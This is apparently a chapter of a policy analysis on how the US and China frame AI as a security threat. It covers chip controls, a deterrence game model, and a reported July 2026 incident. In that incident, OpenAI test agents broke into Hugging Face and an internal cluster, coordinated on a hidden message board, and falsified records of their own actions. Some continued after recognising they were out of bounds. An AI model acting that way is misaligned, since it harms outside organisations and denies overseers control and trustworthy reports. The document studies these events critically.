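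*Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that, less than two weeks later, Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by six weeks. The company also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve future ones. Nothing shows that the November statement caused the delay. Six weeks is a small but real sacrifice for a company in a race, and the request to Congress included a specific measure, unlike the 2023 statement. Foreign governments may still be wary. In 1946, Moscow suspected that the Baruch Plan would preserve an American lead, and a pause designed by the leading American companies could raise the same suspicion in Beijing.

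### What the statements achieved

The experts succeeded most clearly in getting officials to repeat their language. Von der Leyen quoted them directly, and within a year of the 2023 statement the United States had signed two texts that mention loss of control and China had signed one. The experts can't take all the credit, because ChatGPT had already made governments feel they had to discuss AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" (MIRI, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026), but even this falls short of saying that AI threatens humanity's survival.

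None of the summits produced a commitment in the sense used here, so states had nothing to comply with. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, quoted the 2023 statement in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) and described international efforts since then as "mostly disjointed and reactive".

Experts have had the least success with governments, the audience they most need. Before a UN meeting on AI governance in the summer of 2026, organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Brookings. Most groups ranked safety first. Governments were the only group to rank building their own AI capacity first.

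## How the United States and China frame AI as national security

A government that puts its own AI capacity first usually has a rival in mind. The fullest American statement of that view came from outside government, in *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay on superintelligence.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, so the country that had them could make decades of military progress in a few years. He compares this advantage to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against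 a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles.

He names China as the rival and argues that it could make good enough chips, build power stations faster than the United States and steal the algorithms from poorly guarded American labs. He also fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence would be permanent, because its robot police would never rebel. In the terms of securitization theory, his referent object is the "free world" under American leadership, and the main threat to it is the Chinese Communist Party. He also worries about loss of control, but mostly as a risk that a close race would increase.

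The exceptional measure appears in a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, where Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of superintelligence by about 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge, perhaps under contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He argues that startups cannot keep out Chinese spies, that no company head should command such a weapon, and that only a government has a chain of command suited to urgent safety decisions. He calls his claim "not normative, but descriptive", though he also calls the Project the only sane option.

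Kannegieter (2024) objected that the essay's short timelines rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The timelines have held up fairly well, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. But those labs are still private companies, and the merger hasn't happened.

### Whether a lead buys time

Gideon Futerman, who writes online as Deogin, used Sears's theory to argue that Aschenbrenner's essay helps bring about the race it predicts. The Project would cost so much, by Aschenbrenner's own estimates, that the US government would pay for it only if it thought the nation's survival was at stake. If nobody persuades the government of that, states would sacrifice less by pausing than people assume, because they would only be giving up something expensive and dangerous. Futerman adds that superintelligence does not exist yet, so neither power would have to surrender an arsenal,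 as the United States would have had to in 1946.

Futerman also argues from Aschenbrenner's own premise that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. If it could, a nuclear power that saw it coming would have a reason to attack first. Futerman says Aschenbrenner underrates this danger, which is a little unfair, because Aschenbrenner expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous". But Aschenbrenner treats the danger as a reason to hurry and to guard the data centers, when it is at least as good a reason not to start.

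The best reply to Futerman is that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. If two rivals are two months apart, neither dares to stop and check whether it can control what it is building. With a lead of two years, the United States could delay for six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power to safety research. Once it was clearly going to win, it would offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for safety rules. Aschenbrenner calls a treaty before that point "fanciful". A country that cheated on an arms treaty in the 1980s gained little from a few extra warheads, but a few months of cheating on an AI treaty might bring a permanent advantage.

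Futerman's historical cases don't fully answer this argument, because a cheat would not have gained so much so quickly in any of them. But the argument depends on a government being willing to give up some of its lead. The United States kept building the atomic bomb after the German effort had failed, and in the late 1950s it feared a nonexistent "missile gap" in Moscow's favor. Officials who had won trillions of dollars by warning about China would find it hard to announce a six-month delay. The lead is also short. The best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's bad case than to his good one.

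*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* takes a position between the two. It argues that the effect of a national framing depends less on whom a government wants to protect than on which threat it names and how it responds. If Washington makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies, it also keeps those models from terrorists. If it makes them stop their models from helping with biological weapons, people in other countries are safer too. The same framing does harm when it leads a government to militarize AI or race to develop it. This argument seems right for theft and misuse, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, since a company can guard a system perfectly and still be unable to control it.

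### The framing in American policy

American agencies have described AI in different ways. The same analysis compares President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI with a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress. The commission mentioned China 696 times. About 11 percent of the coded passages in its report concerned militarization and 3 percent concerned regulation, compared with under 2 percent and 20 percent in Biden's order. The analysis suggests that an institution's job shapes its language, and that the party in power may matter too. The two documents come from different institutions and different administrations, so comparing them can't separate these explanations.

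Since then, the language of rivalry has become more common. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another body that advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, in which Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security.

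Policy writers have worked out what a government AI project would involve. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a project built with today's supply chains might put Chinese "trojan horses" in its data centers, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years, which may be too long. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a scenario in which the government takes over AGI development and proposes seven safety features for it. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* is skeptical of such visions but reports that the underlying fears are widespread among defense intellectuals, including the fear that a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenseless.

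Export controls on advanced chips have had more practical effect than any other policy. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licenses to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, citing their military uses, and it tightened the rules a year later. The controls were exceptional for peacetime because they cut American companies off from one of their largest markets in the name of national security.

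The Trump administration has applied the idea unevenly. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of its stronger chips, to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argued that such sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Still, a government convinced that the nation's survival depended on keeping these chips from China would be unlikely to allow their sale in return for a share of the revenue.

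Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule requires licenses for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Congress was considering stricter controls in early December.

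Chip controls could benefit humanity as well as the United States, because they slow one of the two main competitors and Washington could offer to relax them in return for limits on dangerous systems. So far, American officials have mostly justified them by citing China's power. The controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and each success weakens Washington's bargaining position and makes it harder to verify any future treaty by counting chips.

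The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026), described two "barely controlled" AI races, one between companies and one between the superpowers, limited only by money and physical constraints. He saw little sign of an arms control agreement. The chip rule adds another limit, but only for one of the superpowers.

### China's plans for AI

Chinese leaders have also treated AI as a source of national power. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, called AI a new focus of international competition and set a goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In its 2019 white paper, the defense ministry said that "intelligent warfare" was approaching. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China had to become self-reliant in AI chips and software.

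Most Chinese planning is about using AI throughout the economy. Under the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council wants more than 70 percent of its target users to have adopted AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Officials who set such targets are thinking more about factories and hospitals than about superintelligence. If that is Beijing's real priority, China is less focused on the race to superintelligence than Aschenbrenner suggests. But Chinese companies such as DeepSeek openly aim at AGI, and the government could change its priorities quickly if they came close to building it.

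Vuori explains in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) that, under Xi's doctrine, officials should plan development and security together and give them equal weight. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who promises AI *anquan* may mean a reliable product, a stable society or a safe state.

Chinese and US leaders have both explicitly endorsed human control. In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which asks developers to make sure that AI always remains under human control. It also supports testing AI systems according to their level of risk and discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations, in passages quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024). In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear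 weapons. None of these statements acknowledges in words that AI threatens humanity, because wanting people to control AI is different from warning that humanity may not survive if they don't.

Wasil and Durgin also quote a 2024 Chinese technical standard for companies that offer generative AI. Companies must "treat with caution" any model able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. They must also suspend any user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. Chinese regulators evidently know about loss of control, but in 2024 their rules for controlling what people ask and read were much more detailed.

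### How China has treated earlier claims about humanity

Vuori studied how China responded to the four cases that Buzan and Wæver proposed as macrosecuritizations. During the Cold War, Mao Zedong first joined the Soviet side and later opposed both superpowers. China also took up the war on terror, for example in its treatment of Xinjiang.

Vuori looked for cases of Chinese leaders presenting nuclear weapons as a physical threat to humanity and found none. China has always said it wants to abolish the weapons, but its stated reason is that they serve "hegemony" and imperialism. In Mao's time the authorities treated the claim that the bomb threatened mankind as reactionary. China accepts that climate change is a serious common problem, but it handles the issue as a matter of development and diplomacy and holds that rich countries should bear more of the burden. Environmental and economic officials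 run its climate policy, and the security services play little part.

Overall, Vuori finds that China took up claims promoted by superpowers but not those from campaigners and experts. Warnings about AI come mainly from experts. If the pattern holds, Beijing will keep treating AI as a question of development and governance, and would be more likely to accept AI as an existential threat if Washington declared it one first. I would not rely heavily on this prediction, however.

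The pattern rests on four cases, and the two claims China took up also gave it something it wanted. How useful a claim was to China may explain which claims it took up better than who made them.

Two smaller cases in the book suggest what acceptance might look like. Xi and the state media supported global action against drug-resistant microbes, which some experts call an existential threat to humanity, but lower-level officials and businesses did not change the profitable practices that cause resistance. Against Covid-19, the Chinese government took some of the most drastic measures in the world, but it did so to protect the health of Chinese people rather than humanity.

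### Sincerity and advantage

The Global AI Governance Initiative serves China's interests. It opposes exclusive groups and barriers in the AI supply chain, which would rule out American chip controls. It also calls for sharing AI technology under open-source terms, which suits a country trying to catch up, and favors the United Nations, where developing countries have most of the votes. Xi announced it the day after Washington tightened its chip rules in October 2023, though the forum where he spoke had been planned long before.

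China's warnings about AI could be sincere even if it benefits from making them. The Communist Party tries to prevent any power from developing outside its control, so it has reason to fear a technology that nobody controls. The technical standard is better evidence of real concern than the initiative, because it binds Chinese companies and wins no votes abroad, although "treat with caution" requires very little of them.

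Vuori describes two ways to read China's conduct, and both apply here. One is that China is being opportunistic. The other is that Chinese leaders need a consistent story about China as a responsible power that resists hegemony and speaks for developing countries, and they accept claims about humanity that fit this story. Vuori finds that phrases such as Xi's "community of a shared future for humankind" mostly serve to calm relations between the great powers, and so to desecuritize them. A leader who believed the story could talk sincerely about human control and still refuse foreign inspectors, because inspection would violate sovereignty.

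The United States would also do badly on this test. Biden administration officials warned of catastrophic AI risks but did not stop any company from training a model, and their successors have mostly dropped the warnings.

### Whether the two sides mean the same thing by safety

Even sincere statements may refer to different dangers. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

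They moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. For each pair of terms they then calculated a score, called normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] / −log₂P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if the two terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always appear together. Guo and Zhang linked the terms with positive scores into a network and measured which terms had the most connections.

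In the European texts, the closest neighbor of "safety" was "health", with a score of 0.52. In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.38), and in the Chinese texts the closest neighbor of *anquan* was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that Europe governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that it would obstruct an agreement even between governments that wanted one.

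The evidence is too thin to support such precise figures. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows of the American texts, according to the published counts. If the window moves one word at a time, a single use of the word could account for all 15. "Stability" appears in 135 Chinese windows, or perhaps nine uses, while the European result rests on many more. Guo and Zhang note that policy texts show how governments mean to regulate, which may differ from what officials do, and that the results cover only a short period. Trump has since revoked the American order they cite.

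They also go too far in saying that their findings undermine the idea of competition over a single asset, because Washington and Beijing can compete for the same chips whatever their regulators mean by "safety". But the difference in meaning still matters. When both governments sign a sentence about AI safety, as they did at Bletchley, one may be thinking of unreliable software and the other of unrest. An agreement on loss of control would have to describe the behavior it forbids, such as a system copying itself without permission.

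### Whether self-interest could be enough

Some writers think rivals could hold back without ever putting humanity first. Nusca (2025), in *Alarms sound over a 'Manhattan Project' for superintelligent AI*, reported on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They argue that the United States should not start a government crash program to build AGI, because China would respond.

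Their alternative is a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival close to dominance could spy on the rival's project, then use cyberattacks to sabotage its model training, and as a last resort bomb its data centers. If every power knows this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. This form of deterrence doesn't require states to trust each other or care about humanity.

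The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name implies. Satellites can detect a missile launch but not better algorithms, and states haven't agreed how close to dominance is too close. A state might therefore strike too late, or strike a project that was no threat. Sabotage also only delays a project, and bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. A state that fears only its rival's success also has no reason to stop its own unsafe project.

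In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions usually used to justify a US race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Those assumptions, which they accept, are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational enough to see this. A rational rival would see the same advantage, so the race would raise the risk of war. It would also push both sides to neglect control of their systems, and the winning government would hold so much power that democracy might not survive. They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

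That conclusion depends on how large each government thinks the dangers are. Someone who thinks engineers will probably solve the control problem and China would not dare to attack can accept both assumptions behind it and still want to race. A government that prefers mutual restraint would also still need a way to check that the other side is restraining itself.

### An example with two powers

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these beliefs. Two powers each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. Winning alone is worth 10, losing is worth −10, and mutual restraint is worth 4 to each. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each is equally likely to win, so the average is 0. If there is a catastrophe, each loses 90, whoever caused it.

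If a lone racer has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, racing alone is worth 10(1 − p) − 90p, or 10 − 100p. Mutual restraint is worth 4, so neither power gains by breaking it once p reaches (10 − 4)/(10 + 90), or 6 percent, even if neither cares about the other's citizens.

The table shows what each choice is worth to one power, assuming p is exactly 6 percent and a second racer adds no further risk.

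| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | −14.8 |
| Race | 4 | −5.4 |

If one power races, the other does much better by racing too. If it holds back, it runs the same risk of catastrophe and also loses the race. If a second racer adds no risk, this is true for any p below 1. The danger that makes mutual restraint stable therefore does not stop a race that has already begun.

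The result would be different if two racers were more dangerous than one, for instance because each cut corners to beat the other. If a lone racer's risk stays at 6 percent, holding back while the other side races is worth −14.8, and joining the race is worth −90 times the combined risk. Holding back is better only if the second racer raises the combined risk above 14.8/90, or about 16.4 percent.

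Aschenbrenner's argument fits into the same example. If a comfortable lead let the United States proceed so carefully that p fell to 3 percent, racing alone would be worth 7, and mutual restraint would no longer be stable. A larger prize would have a similar effect. If winning were worth 50, the threshold would rise from 6 to about 33 percent, while a worse catastrophe would lower it. Aschenbrenner and Futerman disagree largely about these quantities, which nobody knows how to measure.

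The example leaves out other countries and companies, and it assumes that mutual restraint carries no risk. Its main lesson still holds, because it concerns what each power believes about the other. Suppose Washington puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks Beijing puts it at 2 percent. Washington should then expect Beijing to race, because it thinks Beijing sees racing alone as worth 8, twice as much as restraint. Washington's best response is to race too, even though it believes the risk is well above the threshold. If Washington were unsure, it would need to be about 69 percent confident that Beijing would hold back before restraint became the better choice.

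Each power must therefore accept the danger and believe that the other accepts it. Speeches about human control are weak evidence that a government accepts the danger, since one that meant to race could give the same speeches. Limits on its own companies would be stronger evidence. A government that restricts its rival's access to chips but doesn't limit its own labs gives the rival good reason to think it is racing.

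## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents and the reaction to it

Speeches about human control commit a government to little, so some people who worry about AI put their hopes in a "warning shot", a visible but survivable accident that would make rival powers take the danger seriously together. Something like this happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, when hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

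### What the agents did

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software, so it ran them without some of the safeguards that apply when customers use them. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

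OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline. But agents that were stuck found they could use a shared storage system as a message board, and they also reached the internet through it. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The agents took passwords and ran commands on the company's servers, but the only customer content they opened was five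 datasets that seem connected to the test.

METR's investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked. Both companies had at first thought the agents wanted to steal the answers, but the agents had already worked out how to produce them. They believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. The scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

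Several agents noticed that they were going beyond their task. Some refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Another hesitated until a fellow agent wrote "GO" on the message board, which it took as permission.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI to read most of the transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

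OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May. In early July, its security staff wiped the board while repairing an outage, without understanding what it was, and the agents rebuilt it within days. After the attack on Hugging Face, the agents turned to OpenAI's own network, and on July 19 they gained full control of a research cluster before the company began stopping the tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses elsewhere would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in, but that monitoring wasn't running on these tests.

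OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, starting in April. The models had been told they were offline, but someone had left the internet connection open, so they did not have to escape to reach those systems. One older model continued after recognizing that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. On July 30 Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a fault in what the models were trying to do). A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness. By then Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute)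 had reported that a Claude model took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests.

### How events change policy

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely separately. An event can open a "policy window", but someone has to connect a proposal to the problem before attention fades. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which he called "focusing events". These events are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or suggest that worse may come, and the public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time.

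The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 shows how this can work. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade, so draft bills already existed and environmental groups were ready to press for them. Nobody doubted where the oil had come from, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant got at least as much attention, but opponents of nuclear power said it proved reactors were unsafe, while the industry pointed out that the containment had held.

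Roughly, an event changes policy if it attracts attention, a proposal is ready, an organized group can push for it, and people broadly agree on the cause. Kingdon and Birkland were mostly explaining American policy, where one legislature can act. An agreement on AI would need these conditions to hold in the United States and China at the same time.

### The reaction from July to November

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI (2026) admitted on July 21 that its models had done it, and media around the world reported the news. Other AI executives pressed OpenAI for details, according to Fortune (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for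 cyber defense.

On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter opens with the concern that companies are coming close to automating AI research (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). That worry is older than the break-in, so the break-in may not have prompted the letter, but it probably brought it more attention and a warmer reception. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Sam Altman talked with the White House about building such tools, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

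In August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this to both the break-in and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The company's statements differ somewhat on which mattered more. Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Fortune (2026) reports. The break-in clearly prompted some of the response, since OpenAI stopped much of the work on its research clusters immediately afterward and isolated the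 model mainly responsible.

The US government mostly watched. When OpenAI slowed Astra's release, a White House official said that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A government that saw an emergency would probably have wanted more than notice. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and said that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). So far developers had acted voluntarily, and a company can reverse a voluntary decision.

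METR and OpenAI published their reports on August 26. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. METR's Ajeya Cotra called it "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents misbehaving, and security experts told Defense One (2026) that future attacks could make it look quaint. Five days later, Anthropic said the world would benefit if the industry adopted, "as soon as possible", a verifiable way of pacing development together. Its post explicitly connects the growing discussion of pacing to the summer's incidents.

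Reactions in September are harder to connect to the break-in, because a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and a colleague's public estimate of the risk of extinction had raised new alarm. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The UN Security Council heard from AI executives later that month, and at their 2026 summits the United States and China discussed a channel for reporting AI incidents. The timing alone doesn't show that the break-in caused any of these events.

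California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The lawsuit may bring out facts that OpenAI has kept private. But it treats the break-in as a wrong by one company under existing law, which is nearly the opposite of treating it as a threat to humanity.

### Public opinion before and after

Many Americans feared AI well before July 2026. In 2023, 46 percent of the 20,810 adults YouGov polled were very or somewhat concerned that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent expected it to become too advanced for humans to control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

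Few voters treated these fears as a political priority. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026, 27 percent thought AI would likely drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

The figures look higher after the break-in. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on September 30 that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The 73 percent isn't directly comparable with June's 27 percent, because people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. The news reports of a mid-September poll didn't attribute its results to the break-in. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans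 see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) placed that poll "in the wake of warnings from industry figures".

YouGov provides the best comparison because it has tracked the same worry since 2023. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals by September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, moving from 45 to 44 percent. Conservatives heard about the break-in too, so it is unlikely to explain most of the rise among liberals. YouGov had also found overall concern rising during 2025, before the break-in. Part of the explanation may be that AI has become a partisan issue. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent among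 Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. Majorities in both parties still wanted strict regulation.

Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and a computer scientist at Quinnipiac said Americans worry much more about people using AI to do harm than about AI itself. Campaigners can still use the break-in. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) found that an argument for safety guardrails worked with both conservatives and liberals when it started with familiar problems such as jobs and children's safety, then turned to the break-in, and finally to future catastrophe. Participants judged the argument as a whole, so the tests don't show how much the break-in added.

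### Three readings of the break-in

People who saw the break-in as a sign of loss of control could point to agents that recognized they were out of bounds, carried on, organized themselves and tampered with the evidence, all without a human telling them to. OpenAI also says that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might help the group. This reading supports slowing development until companies can show that their systems stay within limits, having outsiders investigate serious incidents, and finding some way to verify both across borders.

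The facts only partly fit the definition of loss of control used here, which requires that people cannot correct or stop the system. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for weeks, mainly because nobody understood what they were doing, and once people understood, they could shut the tests down. OpenAI also found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring about ChatGPT but less so about future models, because developers have to test dangerous abilities somewhere, and a more capable group of agents might hide its messages better.

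On the second reading, OpenAI was careless. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that the security expert Marcus Hutchins wrote on LinkedIn that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers, not his marketing team, would have written his press release. Bruce Schneier asked on his blog why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the federal computer crime law, and compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped the lab. Hutchins thought the law was unclear here, because it punishes people who *knowingly* break in. This reading supports lawsuits, prosecutions and security rules for AI laboratories, all of which a country can pursue without its rivals' agreement. The evidence of carelessness is strong, and comes largely from OpenAI. But Anthropic's incidents, though they had different causes, make it hard to believe that only one company has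 the problem.

Hugging Face drew a third conclusion, that defenders need better AI. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked them because the filters couldn't tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Delangue called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its cyber tools. A government that accepted this conclusion would spread powerful models more widely and probably build them faster, which is nearly the opposite of what it would do if it accepted the first.

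The first two readings are compatible, since a careless company can be the first to run into a general problem. The third also has some merit, because hospitals and banks will need protection whether or not anyone slows down. But the three groups wanted Congress to do different things, and each could cite the break-in as support.

### Whether a warning shot can bring rivals together

The break-in easily got attention, but nobody agreed on its cause. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter was a proposal of sorts, but it called for the ability to slow down later and set no limit that a government could adopt now. More than a thousand employees and their companies could press Washington but had no comparable influence in Beijing.

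The break-in also gave the powers little reason to act together. Nobody died, Hugging Face recovered, and OpenAI admitted responsibility within days. American courts can handle a dispute between American companies. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that American companies are reckless without deciding that China should limit its own companies. So the break-in counts against the idea that *any* frightening accident will bring rivals together, but it is weaker evidence about how they would respond to a much worse one.

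Earlier scares brought rivals together when both felt endangered. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments, and the next year they set up a hotline and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests above ground. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 spread radiation across Europe, and within five months governments had agreed on a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that might affect other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it. The convention did not require them to close reactors, which suggests that even a serious accident may first produce a modest agreement.

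An AI incident would be more likely to persuade states that AI threatens humanity if it did serious damage in both the United States and China, if it involved a careful developer with its normal safeguards on, and if the system kept going after people tried to stop it. Both governments would also need evidence they could examine for themselves. METR's investigation is a useful start, but Beijing is unlikely to trust an American investigation of an American company when the company could edit the report.

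Governments can blame one company and move on when the culprit is obvious, but they may blame each other when it isn't. Hugging Face went about a week without knowing whose agents had attacked it. Schneier thought the same incident would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company instead of OpenAI. If the target had been a power grid or a military supplier, and the first traces had led to a downloadable Chinese model, officials might have had to decide whether to retaliate before anyone discovered that no human had ordered the attack.

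Even if states correctly diagnose the July break-in, it could deepen their rivalry. It showed that AI agents can be unreliable, but also that a few hundred of them can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems within days. A defense ministry may care more about this ability than about the unreliability, and conclude that it needs such agents before its rival has them.

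## The UN Security Council meeting of September 2026

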